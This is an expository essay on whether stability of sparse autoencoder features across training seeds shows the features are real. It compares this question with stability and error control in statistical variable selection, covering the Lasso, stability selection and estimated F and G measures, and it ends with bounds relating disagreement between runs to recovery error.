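# Does Stability Across Training Seeds Show That Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?

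## Sparse autoencoders, training seeds and what "real" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into features that a person can interpret one at a time. It is among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two SAEs that differ only in their seeds can learn different features. Researchers therefore often train several SAEs and look for the features that appear in all of them. These features are stable, but they may not be real in the sense of corresponding to something in the larger network. "Real" has at least three meanings here, and each requires different evidence.

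### From neurons to directions

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector, and each layer computes a new vector from the old one. The entries of the vector are, loosely, the neurons. One way to interpret a model is to collect the inputs on which a single neuron's value is high and look for what they have in common. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

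The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept has its own direction, and few concepts are present in any one token, the overlaps cause little interference. Each neuron's axis then overlaps with many concept directions, so the neuron responds to all of those concepts.

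This picture, in which a language model has a fixed list of true feature directions, is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to concepts that models don't represent as a single straight direction, and to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network that has more neurons than it needs.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE is an attempt to find such directions without knowing them beforehand. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $m$ entries. The encoder computes $n$ numbers from it, where $n$ is usually several times larger than $m$, and the decoder builds an approximation of $x$ out of those numbers:

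$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the $n$ numbers to zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is a direction in activation space, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in $x$. A direction together with its activation value is a latent, or learned feature. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

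The classic training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is needed because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write $x$ as a sum. It penalizes latent activity, with strength $\lambda$. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change when an active latent's value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. An SAE could lower the L1 penalty without changing anything else by making every $f_i$ smaller and every $d_i$ longer, so most training recipes fix each $d_i$ at length one. The penalty still causes shrinkage, in which latents that should be strongly active come out too weak.

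TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest encoder values on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ latents per input across a batch, so one input can use more than $k$ and another fewer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set values below it to zero. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one model.

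Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; in a TopK SAE it equals $k$. Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In the main setting of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a TopK SAE describes each activation from the language model GPT-2 with 64 latents out of 16,384 and reaches an explained variance of 0.892.

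Some latents stop activating. According to Barez and colleagues, these dead latents make up 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for more than 20 consecutive batches of 8,192 tokens, and they add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct. A latent that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so if it stops activating early in training, its direction stays near its random starting point and will rarely match any latent in another run.

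Agreement between dictionaries has to be measured separately, because SAEs can score well on these measures and still find different directions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a hundredth of the usual amount of data. Reconstructions from these SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those from the fully trained SAE, but in one configuration hardly any latents matched closely between the two.

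### What the seed changes

The seed is the number that starts a training run's random number generator. In the two most detailed studies of seed dependence, it controls only the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same sampling order in every run. The language model, the layer, the text, the SAE's architecture and size, and the optimiser settings also stay fixed.

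The loss is not convex and has many local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Training from different starting points can therefore lead to different optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to this, and suspect that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes it worse.

Anything that the runs share can also make them agree. For example, one group reported positive results from matching latents between SAEs from adjacent layers of the language model Gemma 2. The SAEs came from a public collection called Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on that shared seed.

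### Comparing two runs

Latents have no natural order. If latents 5 and 900 trade places in both the encoder and the decoder, the SAE computes exactly what it did before. A comparison must therefore first decide which latent of one run to hold against which latent of the other. The usual yardstick is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{\langle d,d'\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert},$$

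which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose that runs A and B have three latents each, in a space of three dimensions. Run A has learned $a_1=(1,0,0)$, $a_2=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $a_3=(0,0,1)$. Run B has learned $b_1=(0.96,0.28,0)$, $b_2=(0,0.28,0.96)$ and $b_3=(0,1,0)$. Their cosine similarities are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
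| $a_2$ | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent of run A its most similar latent in run B. Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ both go to $b_1$, and $a_3$ goes to $b_2$. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three latents of run A have a counterpart, although none of them is matched to $b_3$. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The best total is 2.52, from pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_3$ with $b_2$, and $a_2$ with $b_3$. The last pair has a similarity of 0.60, so only two of the three pairs pass the cut-off.

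Neither answer is wrong. Run B does contain a direction close to $a_2$, but it has one latent in a region where run A has two. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which run we start from. If we start from run B, $b_3$ has no match closer than 0.60, so only two of run B's three latents have a counterpart. On trained language models, the choice of rule has mattered little. Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same fraction of shared latents under both rules, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped at 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

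The choice of what to compare matters more, at least in principle. Decoder cosine compares the directions of two latents without accounting for when they are active. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that latents can match perfectly on one of these measures and not at all on the other, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, run B might split a latent into two that keep the original direction but are each active on a different half of the inputs. These two have a decoder cosine of 1 but are never active together. Two latents can also always activate together but point in perpendicular directions. A third option is to compare the latents' effects on the model's output, and this similarity can also differ from decoder similarity.

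In practice the gap between decoder similarity and activation similarity looks smaller. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. They report a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between the two measures among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5. They used the decoder because comparing it takes less compute and because it reflects what a latent contributes to the reconstruction. So a high decoder cosine is decent evidence that two latents also activate on similar inputs, though this result comes from one pair of SAEs on one small model.

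### Three measures of stability

The fraction of shared latents is the simplest summary. Paulo and Belrose define it strictly. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cut-off is needed because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the encoder and the decoder can agree on a partner that is only moderately similar. The value 0.7 is a convention, and corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That is a strict requirement in several hundred dimensions, where random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, though it would be a loose one in three dimensions.

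Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use an average with no cut-off, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ latents each it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert},$$

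where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The absolute value means that opposite directions count as the same. For the three-latent example the result is (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.96)/3 = 0.84. If the true directions are known, they can take the place of one of the two dictionaries, and the same formula then measures recovery. Song and colleagues call that version GT-MCC, for ground truth.

PW-MCC is an average, so the same value can occur with very different fractions of shared latents. If every matched pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69 and the fraction of shared latents would be zero. PW-MCC would also be 0.69 if 69 per cent of the pairs were identical and the rest perpendicular, but then 69 per cent of the latents would be shared.

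Both measures describe whole dictionaries. Reappearance probability, from Gerasimov and colleagues, gives each latent a score of its own. They train $N+1$ SAEs, take one as the anchor, and for each latent in it count how many of the other $N$ contain at least one direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more:

$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

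This is nearest-neighbour matching, so $a_2$ in the example would count as reappearing in run B. The main experiment used 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons per latent. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95), unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer), and neither if it falls in between.

### Three senses of "real"

A latent might be called real if its direction helped generate the data. Suppose that activations arise as $x=D^*z^*+\epsilon$, where $D^*$ is a fixed dictionary of true features, $z^*$ is a sparse vector of their amounts and $\epsilon$ is noise. A latent is then real if it matches a column of $D^*$. The dictionary is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it up to reordering and rescaling, which can be settled mathematically for stated conditions. When researchers build $D^*$ themselves, they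 can test recovery directly by computing GT-MCC. They can't do this for a language model, because they don't have $D^*$ and don't know whether one exists.

A latent might instead be real because the network uses it. The SAE's loss doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on the reconstruction of $x$ and not on the layers that read $x$. A direction could explain much of the variation in the activations even if later layers ignore it. Barez and colleagues raise the broader worry that an SAE, as a stand-in for the network, may contain features that the network lacks. Evidence about use comes from interventions, and Barez and colleagues list three tests. Removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and the effect should be confined to that concept (specificity). Retraining the SAE with a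 new seed doesn't intervene on the network, so agreement between seeds is only indirect evidence about use.

The remaining sense of "real" is that the features form a canonical description, one that any competent analysis would reach. Song and colleagues describe the hope as a set of features that is "unique, complete, and atomic", meaning that there is only one such set, that nothing is missing from it and that its members do not divide further. Seeds bear directly on uniqueness. If one method applied to the same data gives different dictionaries from different starting weights, that counts strongly against uniqueness. Agreement is weaker evidence for it, because changing only the starting weights is about the easiest test available. Harder tests would change the SAE's size, its sparsity rule, the training text or the whole method. Agreement on a set of latents also doesn't show that the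 set is complete or its members atomic. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique description of a network at all.

Researchers tend to mix these senses of "real" when they argue from stability. Paulo and Belrose conclude from disagreement between seeds that an SAE offers a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a universal list of the features "truly used" by the model. That conclusion concerns both whether the description is canonical and whether the model uses the features. Song and colleagues treat agreement as a proxy for recovering the true dictionary when that dictionary is unknown, but they warn that consistent features can still give unfaithful explanations. Both arguments need a link between stability and the relevant sense of "real", and the measures do not provide one. With everything else fixed, a training procedure that started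 from the same weights for every seed would score a perfect 1 on all three measures, whatever it had learned.

If the same latents return under every seed, does it follow that they are the true ones, or that they include most of the true ones? And if a latent fails to return, is it false? Statisticians who choose variables for regression models faced the same questions before SAEs existed, and they could use simulated data, where the true variables are known, to count how many they had chosen correctly.

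## Variable selection: why a repeatable method can still be wrong

Variable selection is the problem of finding, among many measured quantities, the few that affect an outcome. A standard example is a dataset on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which records the activity of 4,088 genes in 71 samples and the rate at which each sample produced vitamin B2. The aim is to find the genes that influence production. In a linear regression model the outcomes $y$ are weighted sums of the measurements plus noise,

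$$y=X\beta^*+\varepsilon ,$$

where each row of $X$ holds one sample's measurements of $p$ variables. The true variables are those with non-zero coefficients in $\beta^*$.

When there are more variables than samples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. The Lasso, probably the best-known method, picks the $\beta$ that minimises $\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$. The second term is the same L1 penalty as in the classic SAE loss, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The selected variables are those with non-zero coefficients. Unlike an SAE's features, the columns of $X$ are fixed in advance, so variable 17 is the same variable in every run and two selections can be compared without matching.

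The selections are often unstable. *Exploiting disagreement between high-dimensional variable selectors for uncertainty visualization* (Yuen and Fryzlewicz, 2020) reports that five common methods selected widely varying sets of variables on the vitamin dataset. Even a single method can select very different variables when a few samples are removed. Statisticians measure this instability by running the method on random subsets of the samples (subsampling), on samples drawn with replacement (resampling), or on data with a little added noise (perturbation). They vary the data because varying the starting point would usually be uninformative. The Lasso's loss, for example, is convex, so with $\lambda$ fixed it has no inferior local optima where a run could get stuck.

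Low instability does not show that a method selects the right variables. *Performance Assessment of High-dimensional Variable Identification* (Yu, Yang and Yang, 2018) points out that a method can also be stable because it selects too few. Its extreme case is the intercept-only model, which predicts the average outcome for every sample and uses no variables. This model makes the same selection on every subsample but never finds a true variable. Instability measures detect only errors that vary from run to run, so they miss errors that every run repeats, such as leaving out the same weak variables.

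### Scoring a selection against the truth

If the true set is known, as it is in a simulation, we can count both kinds of error directly. Let $A^*$ be the set of true variables, $A$ the selected set, and $|A|$ the number of variables in $A$. Precision is the share of selected variables that are true, and recall is the share of true variables that the method selected:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap A^*|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap A^*|}{|A^*|}.$$

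The F-measure is their harmonic mean and the G-measure their geometric mean:

$$F(A;A^*)=\frac{2|A\cap A^*|}{|A|+|A^*|},\qquad G(A;A^*)=\frac{|A\cap A^*|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|A^*|}}.$$

Both $F$ and $G$ run from 0 to 1 and reach 1 only when the method selects exactly the true variables. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the first three of seven variables are true, and a method selects those three and one other. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so $F=6/7\approx0.86$ and $G=\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$. If the method instead selects two true variables and one false one, precision, recall, $F$ and $G$ are all 2/3.

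$F$ and $G$ both penalise omissions slightly more than false additions. With three true variables, one omission lowers $F$ to 0.80, while one false addition lowers it to 0.86. This is useful when the concern is methods that select too few variables.

Stability and correctness can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 variables are true, and compare three hypothetical methods. Method A selects the same single true variable every time. Method B selects a new random set of 8 true variables and 2 false ones in each run. Method C selects the same 10 false variables every time. The last column of the table gives the average Jaccard overlap between two runs, which is the number of variables selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one.

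| Method | Precision | Recall | F | G | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same true variable | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1 |
| B: random 8 true, 2 false | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| C: same 10 false variables | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two runs of method B share about 6.4 of the roughly 13.6 variables that appear in either run. This is the worst overlap of the three methods, although B is by far the best on $F$ and $G$. Method A has the parsimony problem in a milder form than the intercept-only model. Method C selects the right number of variables but makes the same wrong choices in every run, so it is perfectly stable.

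### Correcting stability for chance

Jaccard overlap has a known defect as a measure of stability, because it rises with the size of the selected sets even when the selections are random. Two random choices of 9 variables out of 10 must share at least 8, so their overlap is at least 0.8. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 published stability measures and found that none had all five properties they considered essential. They required a measure to allow selections of varying size, fall as the selection of individual variables becomes more variable, and stay within fixed bounds. It also had to reach its maximum exactly when all selections are identical, and have the same expected value for random selections whatever their size.

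Their own measure has all five. Over $M$ runs, let $s_j^2$ be the sample variance of the indicator that is 1 when a run selects variable $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar k$ be the average number of selected variables. Then

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}.$$

The measure is one minus a ratio. The numerator is the variance in whether a variable is selected, averaged across variables. The denominator is the variance expected if each run selected the same number of variables as before but chose them at random. Identical selections therefore give 1, and random selections give 0 on average. Nogueira and colleagues show that the measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, when there are two categories. They use a scale from the literature on kappa that rates values above 0.75 as excellent and values below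 0.40 as poor.

For method B, each true variable has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and each false one has a variance of about 0.022, so the variance averages 0.036 across all 100 variables. Choosing 10 of the 100 at random would give 0.09, so $\Phi$ is about 0.60, in the middle of the scale. Methods A and C still score 1. The correction removes the agreement that set size alone would produce, but the formula doesn't take into account which variables are true. $\Phi$ is undefined for the intercept-only model only because $\bar k=0$ makes the denominator zero.

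Nogueira and colleagues justify measuring stability by arguing that if tiny changes in the data lead to very different conclusions, perhaps the output should not be trusted to reflect the underlying mechanism. This is a reason to be wary of unstable methods, but not a reason to trust stable ones. Even the wariness can be excessive, since Method B is unstable but each of its selections is 80 per cent correct.

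Stability is also harder to measure when variables are similar. If two genes rise and fall together, a method may select one in the first run and the other in the second, and an ordinary stability measure counts this as disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that allow for such similarity and computes them for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven variables. The one adjusted measure that didn't correct for chance gave very different results from the rest, so a measure that allows for similarity still needs that correction.

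Tuning a method for stability can lead to the parsimony problem, because a heavier penalty leaves fewer variables on which repeated selections can differ. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, simulated 50 samples of 500 variables, two of them true. The penalty that gave the best cross-validated predictions produced unstable selections. They propose using the smallest penalty at which $\hat\Phi$ reaches 0.75, to lose as little predictive accuracy as possible. Taking the smallest matters because a rule that simply maximised $\hat\Phi$ would rate method A as highly as a method that found all ten true variables every time.

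### Stability selection: the best case for repetition

Method B also shows how repetition can help. Over many runs, it selects each true variable 80 per cent of the time and each false one about 2 per cent of the time. Keeping every variable that appears in more than half of the runs gives exactly the true set, even though no single run did.

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this idea into a general procedure. It runs the Lasso or another selection method on a random half of the samples and records the selected variables. It repeats this about 100 times and keeps the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $\pi$, typically between 0.6 and 0.9. Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probability is similar to this selection frequency, with seeds in place of half-samples and latents in place of variables.

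What makes the procedure more than a rule of thumb is a bound on false selections. If $V$ is the number of false variables that it keeps, and $q$ is the average number that the underlying method selects on a half-sample, then

$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 variables, a threshold of 0.9 and a method that selects 28 variables at a time, this comes to just under one expected false selection.

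The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the false variables are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their selection probabilities, so all are equally likely to be selected. Together these assumptions imply that each false variable is selected on a half-sample with probability at most $q/p$. Two halves that do not overlap are independent, so the probability of selecting the same false variable on both is at most $(q/p)^2$. A variable selected on a share $\pi$ of random halves must be selected on both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of such splits. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean, a false variable therefore reaches the threshold $\pi$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ false variables gives the bound.

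The squaring step needs two independent samples, but SAE runs that differ only in their seeds share all their training data. A misleading pattern in that data can affect every run in the same way, so this argument gives no bound for these runs.

The procedure works well in the setting it was designed for. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took a version of the vitamin dataset with 115 samples and shuffled the values of all but 6 genes across samples, which made the shuffled genes irrelevant. The Lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection selected were all unshuffled. They also simulated outcomes using two real sets of measurements, where exchangeability probably fails. Stability selection found nearly as many true variables as the cross-validated Lasso and made far fewer false selections. The number of false selections stayed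 close to the intended limit.

But a false variable can be stable when the assumptions fail. In another simulation by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, two independent variables each have a coefficient of 1, and a third has a coefficient of 0 but a correlation of $\rho$ with both. The third variable's covariance with the outcome is $2\rho$, while that of each true variable is 1. Once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, the false variable looks more relevant than either true one, and the Lasso always includes it. Taking half of the samples does not exclude the false variable, because the same correlations are present in every half.

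A different kind of variation does help. The randomised Lasso multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in each run. In some runs this puts the third variable at a disadvantage, so its selection frequency falls well below those of the true variables, which stay close to 1. The same false variable therefore looks stable under one perturbation and unstable under another. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasises that the success of stability selection in general depends on how well the selection frequencies rank the variables.

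The bound also does not account for true variables that the procedure misses, so an empty selection satisfies it. Suppose that method B's selections vary in the same random way from one half-sample to the next. At a threshold of 0.6, the bound allows 5 false selections, but in the long run the procedure keeps exactly the ten true variables. Raising the threshold to 0.9 tightens the bound to 1.25, but the procedure then selects nothing and has a recall of zero, because the true variables have a selection frequency of only 0.8. Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe the method as conservative and note that with too large a penalty, the randomised version still avoids false variables but may miss important ones.

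Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by running the method on pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data and bounding how many variables with a low selection probability are kept. For example, with 1,000 variables, a method that selects 50 at a time, and a threshold of 0.6, their procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many variables of below-average selection probability as a single run does. The bound holds for any selection method, however bad, but it no longer refers to true and false variables. The misleading third variable in the Lasso example has a high selection probability, so keeping it does not count as an error.

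Shah and Samworth defend this change. They regard selection probabilities as the fundamental quantities, because a procedure built on repeated selections can only be as good as the method it repeats. They bound the number of low-probability variables selected for thresholds above one half, and the number of high-probability variables left out for thresholds below one half. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) gives bounds on both false positives and false negatives, but it assumes that a variable's selection probability reflects whether the variable is truly relevant, which is the point in question.

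Strict control of false selections can leave too few variables to predict well. Shah and Samworth classified colon tissue as tumour or normal using 1,908 genes measured in 62 samples. Always answering "tumour" gives an error rate of 33.3 per cent. They set the threshold with the original bound, allowing 0.1 expected low-probability selections. When the underlying method selected 8 genes at a time, the procedure kept 0.5 genes on average and reduced the error by 4.9 percentage points. When it selected 12 at a time, the procedure kept an average of 0.0 genes, to one decimal place, which is in effect the intercept-only model again, and the error did not fall. Their own tighter bounds, which assume a certain shape for the distribution of selection frequencies, kept between 1.1 and 2.3 genes on average at the same nominal level and reduced the error by 12.8 to 16 percentage points.

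### Estimating F and G when the truth is unknown

Since stability cannot replace $F$ and $G$, Yu and colleagues tried to estimate the two measures from data. They collect a set of candidate models $A^1,\dots,A^K$, give each a weight $w_k$ that is meant to be large when the candidate is close to the truth, and average the scores that the selection $A$ would get if each candidate were true:

$$\hat F(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{2|A\cap A^k|}{|A|+|A^k|},\qquad \hat G(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{|A\cap A^k|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|A^k|}}.$$

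The weights add up to 1. (The paper prints $\hat G$ with an extra factor of 2, which does not fit its definition of $G$ and would allow values above 1.)

In the seven-variable example, variables 1, 2 and 3 are true and the selection is 1, 2, 3 and 7. Suppose there are two candidates, {1, 2, 3} with weight 0.7 and {1, 2} with weight 0.3. The selection scores 6/7 against the first and 2/3 against the second. The weighted average is 0.80, a little below the true value of 0.86.

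With few variables, the candidate models can be all possible subsets of them. With thousands, Yu and colleagues run the Lasso and two relatives, SCAD and MCP, whose penalties level off for large coefficients. They then collect the models that each method produces as its penalty varies. They weight these candidates in two ways. Adaptive regression by mixing (ARM) fits each candidate on half of the samples, scores its predictions on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. BIC-p uses a modified Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of variables. Both add an extra penalty on larger models to account for the huge number of possible models.

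The estimates are accurate in large samples if the weights satisfy a condition called weak consistency:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,|A^k\,\triangle\,A^*|}{|A^*|}\to0 \quad\text{in probability as the number of samples grows.}$$

$A^k\,\triangle\,A^*$ is the set of variables in exactly one of the two models. The condition requires the weight to concentrate on candidates with few errors relative to the size of the true model. In the example above, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

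Yu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, $\hat F$ and $\hat G$ converge uniformly to the true $F$ and $G$, meaning that the largest error over all possible selections goes to zero. For $F$, this is because a candidate that differs from the truth in $D$ variables gives any selection a score within $3D/|A^*|$ of the true score. The error of $\hat F$ is therefore at most three times the quantity in the condition.

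The theorem therefore depends on the weights being weakly consistent, which nobody can check on real data because the condition involves $A^*$. In the version accepted by the journal *Statistica Sinica*, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail when all the candidates are poor. They also add a result for the usual case, in which the candidates are only a fraction of all possible models. If the weights over all subsets would be weakly consistent, the candidates are good enough as long as their share of that total weight does not shrink towards zero.

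In easy simulations, the estimates are close to the true values. With 200 samples and 8 independent variables, 3 of them true, the true $F$ of MCP averaged 0.968 over 100 repetitions and the BIC-p estimate averaged 0.961. The estimates are also close in high dimensions. With 2,000 variables and the same three true ones, the Lasso selected so many false variables that its true $F$ was only 0.154, and the BIC-p estimate was 0.159.

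The fourth example is harder. It has 200 samples and 30 variables, of which 15 are true. Five of these have coefficients of 10.5, five have coefficients of 5.5 and five have coefficients of only 0.5, and neighbouring variables are correlated. The averages for the four selection methods that Yu and colleagues tested were:

| Selection method | True F | ARM estimate | BIC-p estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
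| Adaptive Lasso | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.876 |
| SCAD | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.913 |
| MCP | 0.751 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Lasso | 0.720 | 0.493 | 0.616 |

For MCP, the BIC-p estimate is 0.932, when the true value is 0.751. Both sets of weights correctly rank the Lasso last, but they reverse the order of the other three methods, so an analyst who trusted either set would choose MCP even though the adaptive Lasso is better.

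Yu and colleagues attribute the overestimate to recall. The heavily weighted candidates leave out true variables with small coefficients, and correlations between variables make this worse. If MCP selects exactly the ten stronger variables, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its $F$ is 0.8. But if all the heavily weighted candidates also consist of those ten variables, $\hat F$ is close to 1. The parsimony problem therefore affects the estimate too, because the selection and the candidates omit the same variables and the omission counts as agreement.

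Yu and colleagues also compute the standard deviation of the candidates' scores around $\hat F$ and prove that it goes to zero under weak consistency. But it is small whenever the heavily weighted candidates resemble one another, including when they are all wrong in the same way, so a small value does not rule out a shared error.

The estimates are harder to judge on real data. Yu and colleagues applied them to published gene selections for three cancers, and two six-gene sets from the same earlier study, one for colon and one for prostate cancer, received an $\hat F$ of 0.000. The low score seems justified for prostate cancer, where logistic regression on the six genes classified 59.0 per cent of test samples correctly, while every other set reached at least 94 per cent. The evidence is mixed for colon cancer. The six genes did better than the Lasso's selection, which had a higher $\hat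 F$, with logistic regression (83.0 against 80.0 per cent), but worse with a support vector machine (72.4 against 75.8 per cent). An estimate of zero means that a selection shares almost no genes with the favoured candidates, but the selection can still be useful for prediction when many genes carry similar information.

An earlier diagnostic had the same weakness. Nan and Yang (2014), in *Variable Selection Diagnostics Measures for High-Dimensional Regression*, proposed variable selection deviation, the weighted average number of variables on which a selection differs from the candidates. According to Yuen and Fryzlewicz's summary of the paper's simulations, a deviation that is large compared with the selection is a sign that the selection is untrustworthy, but a small one does not guarantee that it is close to the truth. Using several different methods makes a shared mistake less likely,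 but Yuen and Fryzlewicz point out that a false variable can still mislead most methods at once if it happens to correlate strongly with the outcome in the sample.

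## Mathematical results: when agreement between runs implies recovery

Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence than agreement. If two runs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the difference sets a minimum for the error. Matching answers put no limit on the error. Agreement implies recovery only under extra conditions, and mathematicians have worked out several sets of such conditions for sparse data.

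### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that two runs of a variable selection method select the sets $A$ and $B$, and the true set is $A^*$. Every variable on which $A$ and $B$ differ is an error in one of them, because the variable either belongs to $A^*$ or does not. Counting these variables gives the triangle inequality:

$$|A\,\triangle\,B|\le|A\,\triangle\,A^*|+|B\,\triangle\,A^*| .$$

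If two runs differ on $D$ variables, at least one of them makes $D/2$ errors or more. Method B from the previous section, which selects 8 of the 10 true variables and 2 false ones, comes close to this minimum. Two of its runs differ on about 7.1 variables, so they must average at least about 3.6 errors each, and they make 4. Two runs of method C, which always selects the same ten false variables, don't differ at all, so the minimum is zero, but each run makes 20 errors.

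Angles between directions obey the same inequality. If two latents are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, at least one of them is $\theta/2$ or more away from any given true feature. At the usual cosine cut-off of 0.7, the angle is about 46 degrees, so at least one latent is about 23 degrees or more from the true feature and has a cosine of at most 0.92 with it. This is a weak limit for a single pair, because even two perpendicular latents can each be 45 degrees from the same true feature. Each then has a cosine of 0.71 with that feature, enough to count as a match.

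To extend the argument to whole dictionaries, suppose that runs A and B and the true dictionary all have $n$ directions. Match each latent of A to a true feature, and each true feature to a latent of B. This also pairs the latents of A with those of B. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2(1-\cos)$, so the square root of one minus the average cosine behaves like a distance, and

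$$\sqrt{1-\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)}\le\sqrt{1-\text{GT-MCC}(A)}+\sqrt{1-\text{GT-MCC}(B)} .$$

If two runs have a PW-MCC of $p$, at least one of them has a GT-MCC of at most $1-(1-p)/4$. This bound is 0.95 for $p=0.8$ and about 0.83 for $p=0.3$.

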